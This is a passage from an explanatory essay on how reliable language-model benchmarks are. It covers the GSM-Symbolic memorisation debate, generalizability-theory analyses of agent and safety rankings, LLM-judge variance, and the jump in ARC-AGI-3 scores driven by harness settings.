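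Two of those four results are doubtful. In Apple's table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average and standard deviation on the variants (25.6% and 3.25), although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also have the same average and standard deviation as each other. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so someone probably entered one model's results twice in each pair.

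Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a general tendency across seven models from different families, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the declines outweighed the rises. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 when they used the largest model from each family and 0.078 when they used the smallest. They called this weak evidence of a decline.

Mirzadeh's group replied in a later version of their paper that most of the declines were significant by a one-sample t-test. The disagreement is about how much uncertainty to assign to the score on the original 100 questions. For Gemma2-9b-it, whose score fell by 7.9 points, the result varies greatly depending on how that uncertainty is treated.

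| Treatment of the original score of 87% | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| An exact figure, as in Apple's t-test | 0.4 | 19 |
| One more set from the same 100 templates | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| A score on 100 unrelated questions, as in Fisher's test | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The t-test is wrong for this purpose because the original score is also subject to chance. Fisher's test doesn't account for both scores coming from the same templates, so it understates the significance of the drop. Treating the original questions as a fifty-first set accounts for this pairing and gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the drop is significant.

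A new analysis by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, supports this middle position. They reran 20 of the models and allowed each template its own level of difficulty. Scores changed significantly for eight models, including Gemma2-9b. Base Gemma-7b's score did not, which is further reason to distrust its figure in the original table. The count of eight is not corrected for the number of models tested, but chance alone would produce only about one significant change.

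Mirzadeh and colleagues also object to treating success as a matter of probability. They argue that anyone who truly understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in its names. They show that Gemma2-9b doesn't, which is fair evidence that it is inconsistent. But a model can be inconsistent without being less accurate on average, just as compression can change many of a model's answers without lowering its overall score.

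### Larger numbers

The variants may also have been harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that in the paper's example, a problem about a child's toys, the original total was 62 but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that using numbers closer to the original would raise the rate of getting all three calculations right by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini but only 0.8 points for Llama3-8b-instruct. The 4.5-point difference is close to Phi-3.5-mini's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from one template.

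Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic as a cause of the drop and thought it unlikely. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations and a single error makes the final answer wrong, this difference would lower the score by about 2.3 points, less than a third of this model's drop.

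Długosz and colleagues tested the idea across all the templates, and confirmed that the numbers in the variants are systematically larger. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b·V + c·γ + u.

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, γ measures the size of the numbers in the question (the sum of their base-10 logarithms), and u adjusts for the template. If larger numbers cause the whole decline, b should be close to zero once γ is included. For four of the eight models with significant changes, b was no longer significant.

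Długosz's group then rewrote the worked examples in the prompt to find out what was going wrong. When Phi-2 wrote a Python function and left the arithmetic to a computer, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Listing the known quantities before solving helped Gemma-2b, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral did significantly worse on the variants only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. The group could find no explanation for these two except patterns learnt in training.

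These diagnoses are tentative, because a change that is significant with one prompt and not with another may be about the same size with both, and the prompts differ in several ways. When Mirzadeh's group changed only the names, which leaves the arithmetic the same, scores stayed much closer to the originals. This does not rule out memorisation, because a memorised answer is still correct when Oliver is renamed Liam. Changing the numbers makes memorised answers wrong but, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out, it also changes the mathematics of the problem.

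### Five small kiwis

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' study, scores dropped most when a clause that should not affect the answer was added to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

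GPT-4o scored 63.1% on problems of this kind, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on them than on the original problems, so chance doesn't explain the drop. Memorisation doesn't fully explain it either, because the models did far better on ordinary variants, which also had new numbers.

The remaining explanations are that the models' method is brittle or that the added clause makes the question harder and perhaps ambiguous. A reader could reasonably take the mention of small kiwis as a hint not to count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to separate the two explanations. Apple had not released its questions, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses meant to be irrelevant. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did worse with the clauses added. GPT-5.5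 then filtered the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The post concludes that the models had interpreted unclear questions reasonably. That is plausible for many of the clauses, such as one in which officials reclassify three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. But the filter also removed a remark that an item had cost €12 the month before, which most careful readers would ignore. A language model chose which clauses to keep, so it may have discarded the ones that mislead language models. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, often disagreed with it. One judge kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, but the drops in score were indistinguishable from zero either way. The smaller set has too few questions to rule out a drop of several points. People's answers to the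 same questions would be a better test of ambiguity.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses Apple's 100 source problems and alters them in seven ways, each at several strengths. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting context, and the stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format.

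### Tests of later models

Later models still score slightly lower on rewritten questions, but it is unclear whether the drops are more than chance. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to detect wrong answers from a model's internal signals, also tested three models on rewritten GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 1.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1. If the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, as for most of the stronger models in Apple's study, the two smaller drops could easily be chance and the largest would be borderline significant.

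More variants per template would hardly help, because each template has only one original question to compare them with. With 100 templates and a standard error of 3 points, the minimum detectable difference is 8.4 points. Detecting a 2-point drop would require nearly 1,800 templates, more than the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set.

Apple's templates have also been public since 2024, so their variants may no longer be new to a model. Benchmark leaks are still common. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. This probably overcorrects, since a model could have solved some of those questions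 without the leak. Scoring each model only on questions that no model has leaked would be fairer, though those questions might be easier or harder than the leaked ones.

Scale AI kept GSM1k private to prevent leaks, but its leaderboard, *Math*, has been marked out of date since January 2025. Retesting models on each year's AIME is appealing because problems written after a model was trained can't have leaked into its training data, but a year's contests have only 30 problems.

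## Ranking agents across new tasks, software and benchmarks

The rewrite of GSM8K changed only the questions, but tests of AI agents have more parts that can change. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. If one model beats another on an agent benchmark, a buyer may want to know whether it would also win on new tasks, with another scaffold or on another benchmark.

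An experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied only the scaffold. Three models attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which another LLM plays the customer. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
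| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

All three models did worst with ReAct. A scaffold that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can. GPT-4o beat Haiku by one task with the few-shot scaffold and lost to it by one task with ReAct. Fifteen tasks are far too few to establish either difference. Even GPT-4o's drop from 10 tasks to 6, the largest in the table, would have a p-value of at least 0.125 in McNemar's exact test.

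Estimating how much such effects change a ranking requires data on many models, scaffolds and benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a group at Princeton University runs. The data covered 54 models with 13 scaffolds, on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. (HAL counts the same LLM at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) The paper used generalizability theory, which comes from a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and his colleagues on measuring human behaviour. In education, this method can help to decide whether an exam needs more questions or more examiners.

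### Signal and error in a ranking

Generalizability theory treats a result as a sum of effects. In Hardy's analysis, the result is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance that a model completes a task with a given scaffold. Some effects come from the model alone, while others come from a combination, such as a model's special advantage on one benchmark. The variance of each type of effect is called a variance component.

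For a ranking of models, the signal is the variance of the differences between models that persist across tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. The error is the variance of everything that could change the order if the evaluator drew new ones. Reliability is

signal / (signal + error).

A test's reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get across all the conditions of interest. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a test with a reliability of 0.5 ranks a random pair of models correctly three times in four, and one with a reliability of 0.9 does so nine times in ten.

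The next table lists the variance components that affect the ranking. Each variance is the square of a standard deviation that Hardy and colleagues estimated, and the last column gives its divisor when the evaluator averages the results.

| Component | Estimated variance | Divided by the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent differences between models (signal) | 0.61 | (not divided) |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | benchmarks |
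| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | scaffolds |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 | benchmarks × scaffolds |
| Model × task | 0.77 | tasks |
| Remaining variation in a single run | 3.29 | tasks × scaffolds |

"Tasks" here means the total across all benchmarks. The remaining variation is fixed at π²/3, the standard value on the log-odds scale. It includes chance in a single run and any effect specific to one model with one scaffold on one task. HAL rarely repeats a run, so the two can't be separated.

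The table omits effects that are the same for every model, such as a task's difficulty, because they cancel out when models are compared under the same conditions.

### Where extra tasks stop helping

Suppose the persistent differences between models have a variance of 1, the model-by-benchmark effects also have a variance of 1, and nothing else affects the scores. A test with one benchmark then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. As with repeated attempts at one cyber range, adding tasks from the same benchmark can't raise the reliability, because every task gives the same models the same advantage. With nine benchmarks, these advantages partly average out, and the reliability is 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9.

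The result also depends on which models are in the ranking. If the models were half as far apart, the signal would fall to 0.25, and the same nine benchmarks would have a reliability of only 0.25/(0.25 + 1/9), or 0.69. A benchmark that separated the models of 2023 well may therefore be unable to rank today's best models, even if its tasks haven't changed.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

Hardy's group first analysed each benchmark separately and considered two kinds of ranking. Someone choosing a finished product wants to rank systems, each of which is one model with one scaffold, so differences between scaffolds count as signal. Someone ranking the underlying models has to treat a model's advantage with a particular scaffold as error.

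| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
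| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

System rankings are highly reliable, from 0.935 to 0.994, because only the tasks vary. Reliability this high means that the same systems would finish in much the same order on more tasks of the same kind, but not necessarily on other benchmarks.

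The figures for model rankings range from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise them by at most 0.097, the increase on τ-bench Airline, and by only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

The low figures for models are much less certain than they appear in the table, because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, 13 models produced 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models did. With so little overlap, the estimate of how scaffolds affect the ranking depends heavily on the Bayesian analysis's prior assumptions. A low figure for USACO therefore mostly reflects a lack of evidence that its ranking would hold with a different scaffold.

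The uncertainty is large even where more models ran with two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The intervals don't overlap, so the effect of the scaffold does seem to differ between benchmarks.

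Some of the high figures also need careful interpretation. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, and the log-odds scale magnifies small differences between low percentages. SciCode's reliability was lower when Hardy's group repeated the analysis with raw scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that the few-shot scaffold for τ-bench Airline loads worked examples that overlap with the test tasks. HAL's results include that scaffold, and the overlap could inflate its scores.

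Rankings are also easier to reproduce than scores. An easier set of tasks or a better scaffold could raise every model's score without changing their order. These shared effects count as error when the score itself matters, such as if a company will release an agent only if it completes 80% of the tasks. On several of the nine benchmarks, the reliability of models' scores stays near zero even as the number of tasks grows.

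### Spreading the same tasks over nine benchmarks

A ranking on one benchmark is often meant to represent general ability at agent tasks. An advantage that a model has only on that benchmark then counts as error. Hardy and colleagues analyzed all nine benchmarks together. They projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability for models from about 0.44 to 0.75. If scores are normally distributed, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order would rise from 73% to 83%.

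The next table compares other plans using the estimated variances in the reliability formula. Its results differ slightly from the paper's projections, which average over the uncertainty in each variance.

| Runs per model | Benchmarks | Tasks | Scaffolds | Projected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 900 | 9 | 900 | 1 | 0.75 |
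| 90 | 9 | 45 | 2 | 0.79 |

Using ten times as many tasks from one benchmark adds only 0.01. Spreading the original 90 tasks over nine benchmarks adds 0.27. Halving the number of tasks and running each with two scaffolds adds a further 0.07 without increasing the number of runs.

The gain from a second scaffold is the least certain of these. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold effects runs from 0.05 to 0.61, so their variance could be anywhere from near zero to more than half as large as the signal. The plan also requires two scaffolds that work on all nine benchmarks, and HAL has none. Its most widely used scaffold covers eight, and 11 of its 13 scaffolds cover only one.

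Running the full set of HAL benchmarks costs more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100, with a projected reliability of 0.71. Hardy's group tested a similar cut by repeatedly drawing 15 tasks at random from each benchmark and ranking the models again. The top model stayed the same in 83% of the draws, and models moved by an average of four places. Samples this small may be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to decide which of two closely ranked models is better.

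The researchers repeated the pooled analysis with part of the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks taken from 29 benchmarks. Breadth helped there too, but this is weak confirmation because the index covers only nine models and no benchmark contributes more than eight tasks.

### A check against four other benchmarks

These projections assume the statistical model is right. As an outside check, Hardy and colleagues compared their estimate of each model's persistent ability with results on four benchmarks they had not used. For two of these, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, they first removed the closely related HAL benchmark and recalculated the estimates.

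They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For comparison, they did the same for the ranking by each model's plain average score on HAL. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain average | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) |
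| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 (−0.17 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.36 to 0.95) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.87) |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 0.87 (0.38 to 0.98) |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

The estimated ability did better on all four benchmarks, but the samples are very small. Six models make only 15 pairs, so the large gap on τ²-bench comes from putting 14 pairs in the right order instead of 10. The two correlations' intervals overlap on every benchmark. The researchers also calculated intervals for the difference between the correlations, which is the right comparison, and all four included zero.

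They also analyzed all the results together, and the correlations were 0.63 for the estimated ability and 0.43 for the plain average. The intervals still overlap slightly. The 52 observations are not independent either, since 32 of them come from SWE-bench Verified, where several leaderboards report scores for the same 20 models.

The plain average is also a weak baseline. Only nine of the 54 models were tested on all nine benchmarks, so a model's average depends partly on which benchmarks were used. A model tested mainly on SciCode would have a low average even if it were a good model. The estimated ability corrects for this, but so would a much simpler method, such as comparing each model with the others on the same benchmark, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating out scaffolds and tasks.

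The outside check supports the conclusion that results from several agent benchmarks help predict how models rank on another one. A developer who wants to know how many points a new version will gain there would need a prediction interval, which the check doesn't provide.

### Are the benchmarks a random sample?

The projection for nine benchmarks assumes that they are random draws from one population of agent benchmarks, but HAL's organisers chose well-known benchmarks that they could run. Five of the nine mainly involve writing or running code. The "persistent" ability in the analysis is therefore ability averaged over benchmarks like these.

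The formula would work well only if the benchmarks were roughly interchangeable. One way to test this is to compare how they rank agents. Kendall's correlation between two benchmarks' rankings averages only 0.22 across the 36 pairs. It ranges from −0.40, between AssistantBench and SWE-bench Verified Mini, to 0.59, between ScienceAgentBench and τ-bench Airline. CORE-Bench Hard's average correlation with the other benchmarks is 0.38, and USACO's is 0.08.

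Some of this spread must be due to chance. Any pair of benchmarks that includes USACO has at most 13 models in common, and with 13 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.21. Even −0.40 is not very surprising as the lowest of 36 correlations.

These data show no sign that benchmarks on similar subjects give the same agents an advantage. If they did, the nine benchmarks would provide less information than nine independent ones, as with questions about the same passage. The ten pairs among the five coding benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.19, slightly below the average for all pairs.

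Leaving out one benchmark at a time gives clearer evidence that the benchmarks are not interchangeable. According to the formula, going from nine benchmarks to eight should lower the reliability by less than 0.01. But when Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard, the ratio of signal to error fell below 2 (a reliability of 0.67). They traced the drop to a single scaffold, CORE-Agent, with which the models' results differed unusually widely. A large part of the projected reliability of 0.75 therefore depends on one benchmark and the scaffold designed for it. Adding nine benchmarks like USACO would probably improve reliability much less.

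*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, gives some support for splitting ability into a general part and parts specific to each benchmark. It compared six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A structure with one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark fitted the data well and best predicted results that the researchers had held back, though only by a small margin. The study also warns that many of the models are altered copies of a few originals, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The same is true of HAL, to a lesser extent, because it lists some LLMs several times at different levels of reasoning effort.

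The HAL analysis acknowledges most of these limits. It describes its figures as properties of the current leaderboards and models, and notes that developers often design scaffolds together with the benchmarks they are used on. It also stresses that a reliable ranking need not be valid. If all nine benchmarks rewarded the same irrelevant habit, the ranking would be reproducible but wrong.

### Safety scores from five models

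The same method gives much less certain results for safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses.

On average, two scaffolds changed the share of safe responses by less than 1 point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Most copies did not receive the multiple-choice options, so the scaffold in effect changed the question.

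The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. How these two models rank on sycophancy would therefore depend heavily on the scaffold.

Gringras then calculated that a single safety score averaged over all four benchmarks and all four scaffolds had a reliability of 0.251 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.879). The main source of error was that different models did well on different benchmarks, which accounted for about 59% of the variance between the average scores for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The projected reliability with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds was still only 0.51.

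The interval is so wide because the calculation used only five models, as Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. Five models give very little information about how much models differ in general, and more responses from the same five would not help. The interval is also rough, because the bootstrap used to compute it draws five models with replacement, and a typical draw contains only three or four different ones.

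The estimate was also sensitive to small changes in the data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0.00 before faulty records were excluded.

These results don't establish that safety rankings are less reliable than rankings of agents' abilities. With four benchmarks, four scaffolds and many tasks, the variances from HAL imply a reliability of about 0.84 for ability rankings, but Gringras's interval for safety rankings includes that value. The two studies also used different scales, since one analysed percentages and the other log-odds. As Gringras acknowledges, the safety study can't show that a combined score is useless. Its evidence is compatible with both a nearly worthless ranking and a good one, so this particular score isn't a sound basis for approving a model.

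### When another model grades the answers

Many benchmarks have no answer key and rely on another LLM to judge the responses. The judge is then one more condition that could change the ranking. If some judges favour some systems, the reliability with a single judge can't exceed

signal / (signal + variance of the system-by-judge effects),

no matter how many questions the evaluator adds. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit with 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompts each. Nine judges scored the systems' responses from 0 to 5.

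On questions from MT-Bench, the set of conversations that Dutta's group used to test compressed models, the limit was 0.600 with the full panel, which deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.87). On the other three sets of questions, the limit with the current judges was between 0.829 and 0.929. The limit therefore depends on both the benchmark and the pool of judges.

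Anand recommends spending money on judges before questions, and calls questions beyond a modest number nearly worthless. His own estimates for MT-Bench suggest a more balanced approach, because adding judges and adding questions reduce different sources of error. With the nine-judge pool and 30 questions, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 25 judges, largely because the choice of questions also causes error. An unlimited number of judges would raise reliability only to about 0.82. With all 80 of MT-Bench's questions, that limit would be about 0.92.

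The estimates also bear on the dispute about compression. When one judge scores two systems on 80 questions, their scores must differ by more than about 1 point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale to stand out from the noise. All six drops that Dutta's group reported for Llama-2 70B were smaller than that. The threshold is probably too strict for these drops, since judges are less likely to disagree about a model and its compressed copy than about two unrelated systems, but it is still another reason not to read much into them.

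Changing the judges' task helped more than changing the panel. Judges agreed much more closely about the systems when they chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. The limit for a single judge rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, although this experiment had only 11 systems and 19 questions. However, the judges favored the response they saw first, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position. Evaluators can cancel most of this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

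An evaluator could also avoid the limit by using one judge permanently. The way that judge scores systems would then be part of the benchmark, just as a scaffold is part of a finished product. But the ranking would show only how that judge ranks the systems, and it might not hold once the judge's developer withdraws the model.

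## Forecasting scores on a new benchmark, from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

A developer can't tell from a reliable ranking of agents how many points a new version will score, or gain, on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. Scores on two benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, show how hard such predictions are. In February 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best score from a leading model was 0.50%. By September, a newer model had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% with different software around it.

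(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.)

### From puzzles to games

Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker has all the information from the start, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, every task is unique and requires only elementary knowledge of things like objects and shapes.

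ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have no tasks in common, so the total variation distance between them, in the sense used for the algebra and contract questions, is 1.

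The foundation's report on the previous year's competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), said that ARC-AGI-3 would require exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. That statement was a good reason to doubt that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 would carry over, but it wasn't a forecast of the new scores.

The scoring changed as well. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of tasks solved, while an ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions the model takes. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, ten members of the public tried each game, and a typical result among those who completed a level became its human baseline, h. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

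min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for it, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The test stops any attempt that goes past five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's total and the fifth is worth 5/15. The final score is the average over all games, with each game capped at 100%.

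The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. But OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

### The same models on both benchmarks

The scores of 84.6% and 0.50% came from different models. The table shows five models that took both tests. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the semi-private set of 55 games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

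| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.3 | 30.16 |

The figures for Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and use the same reasoning effort on both tests. Opus 4.7's ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first four ARC-AGI-2 scores come from AI Stats, an unofficial list, and their settings may differ from those used for ARC-AGI-3.

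Readers can check three forecasts against the table. The first is of the absolute score. A forecast that the models of early 2026 would score about as well on ARC-AGI-3 as on ARC-AGI-2 would have been wrong by roughly 70 points.

The order of the models was also hard to predict. Among the first four, only two of the six pairs are in the same order on both tests, and the model with the lowest ARC-AGI-2 score has the highest ARC-AGI-3 score. But this reordering is weak evidence of differences between the models, because their ARC-AGI-3 scores are so close to zero. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by completing only the first, easiest level of about four of the 55 games at human efficiency. The difference between 0.50% and 0.20% would be two or three of these first levels. Opus 5 did best on both tests by a wide margin.

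Gains between successive versions were the least predictable. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 6.7 points and the ARC-AGI-3 score fell by 0.3. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 12.5 points and the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 30.0. No fixed ratio between gains on the two tests would have predicted both changes.

### Why the first scores were so low

The new games require abilities that the grid puzzles don't test, and the ARC-AGI-2 scores may also have overstated the models' general reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the private test tasks were no longer very new to them. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, check its own solutions and learn from the correct ones, millions of times.

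The paper's evidence is an excerpt from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In these puzzles, numbers stand for colours, and the model used the right colour for each number although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or named the benchmark. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, which is unsurprising for a benchmark with public examples, but not how many points that familiarity added to its score. Comparing scores on the existing puzzles with scores on new ones of equal difficulty, as was done with GSM8K and its rewritten version, would be better evidence.

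The scoring rule may also explain why the scores later rose so fast. A model that doesn't understand a game scores almost nothing, however close it is to understanding. Once it understands, it usually needs about as many actions as a person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so its score for a level can jump from near 0% to near 100%. ARC Prize had instead predicted that models would keep needing many more actions than people, even in the games they could solve.

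### What the model remembers between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* proposed another reason for the low scores, including GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The foundation's test software, or harness, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. When this record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

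OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of dropping it. The model scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI concluded that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation.

According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It already had reason to distrust special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build some for three public games, then tested them on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another game. Software designed around a few games can thus produce a large gain that doesn't carry over even to other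 games in the same collection. This objection applies less to OpenAI's two settings, because they contain no instructions about how to play.

In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with both of its harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations.

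| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Chance can't explain the rise since March. Because each of the 55 games is scored from 0% to 100%, the standard error of a 62.7% average is at most 6.5 points. This accounts for the choice of games, but not for random variation between a model's runs.

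*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was 54.9 points, not 92.1.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones. The settings raised both models' scores a lot, but Astra is also much better at these games.

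### What OpenAI and the foundation concluded

On its launch page, OpenAI described the 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. At a news conference, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this as about the time when AGI was created, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in a statement for OpenAI that this was effectively human parity on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

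The foundation also regards the result as progress towards generalisation, the ability to deal with unfamiliar tasks. That is plausible, since the private games were designed to differ from the public ones, but the scores alone can't establish it. The format had been public for more than five months, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on many artificial games of the same kind. The published results don't show whether OpenAI did so.

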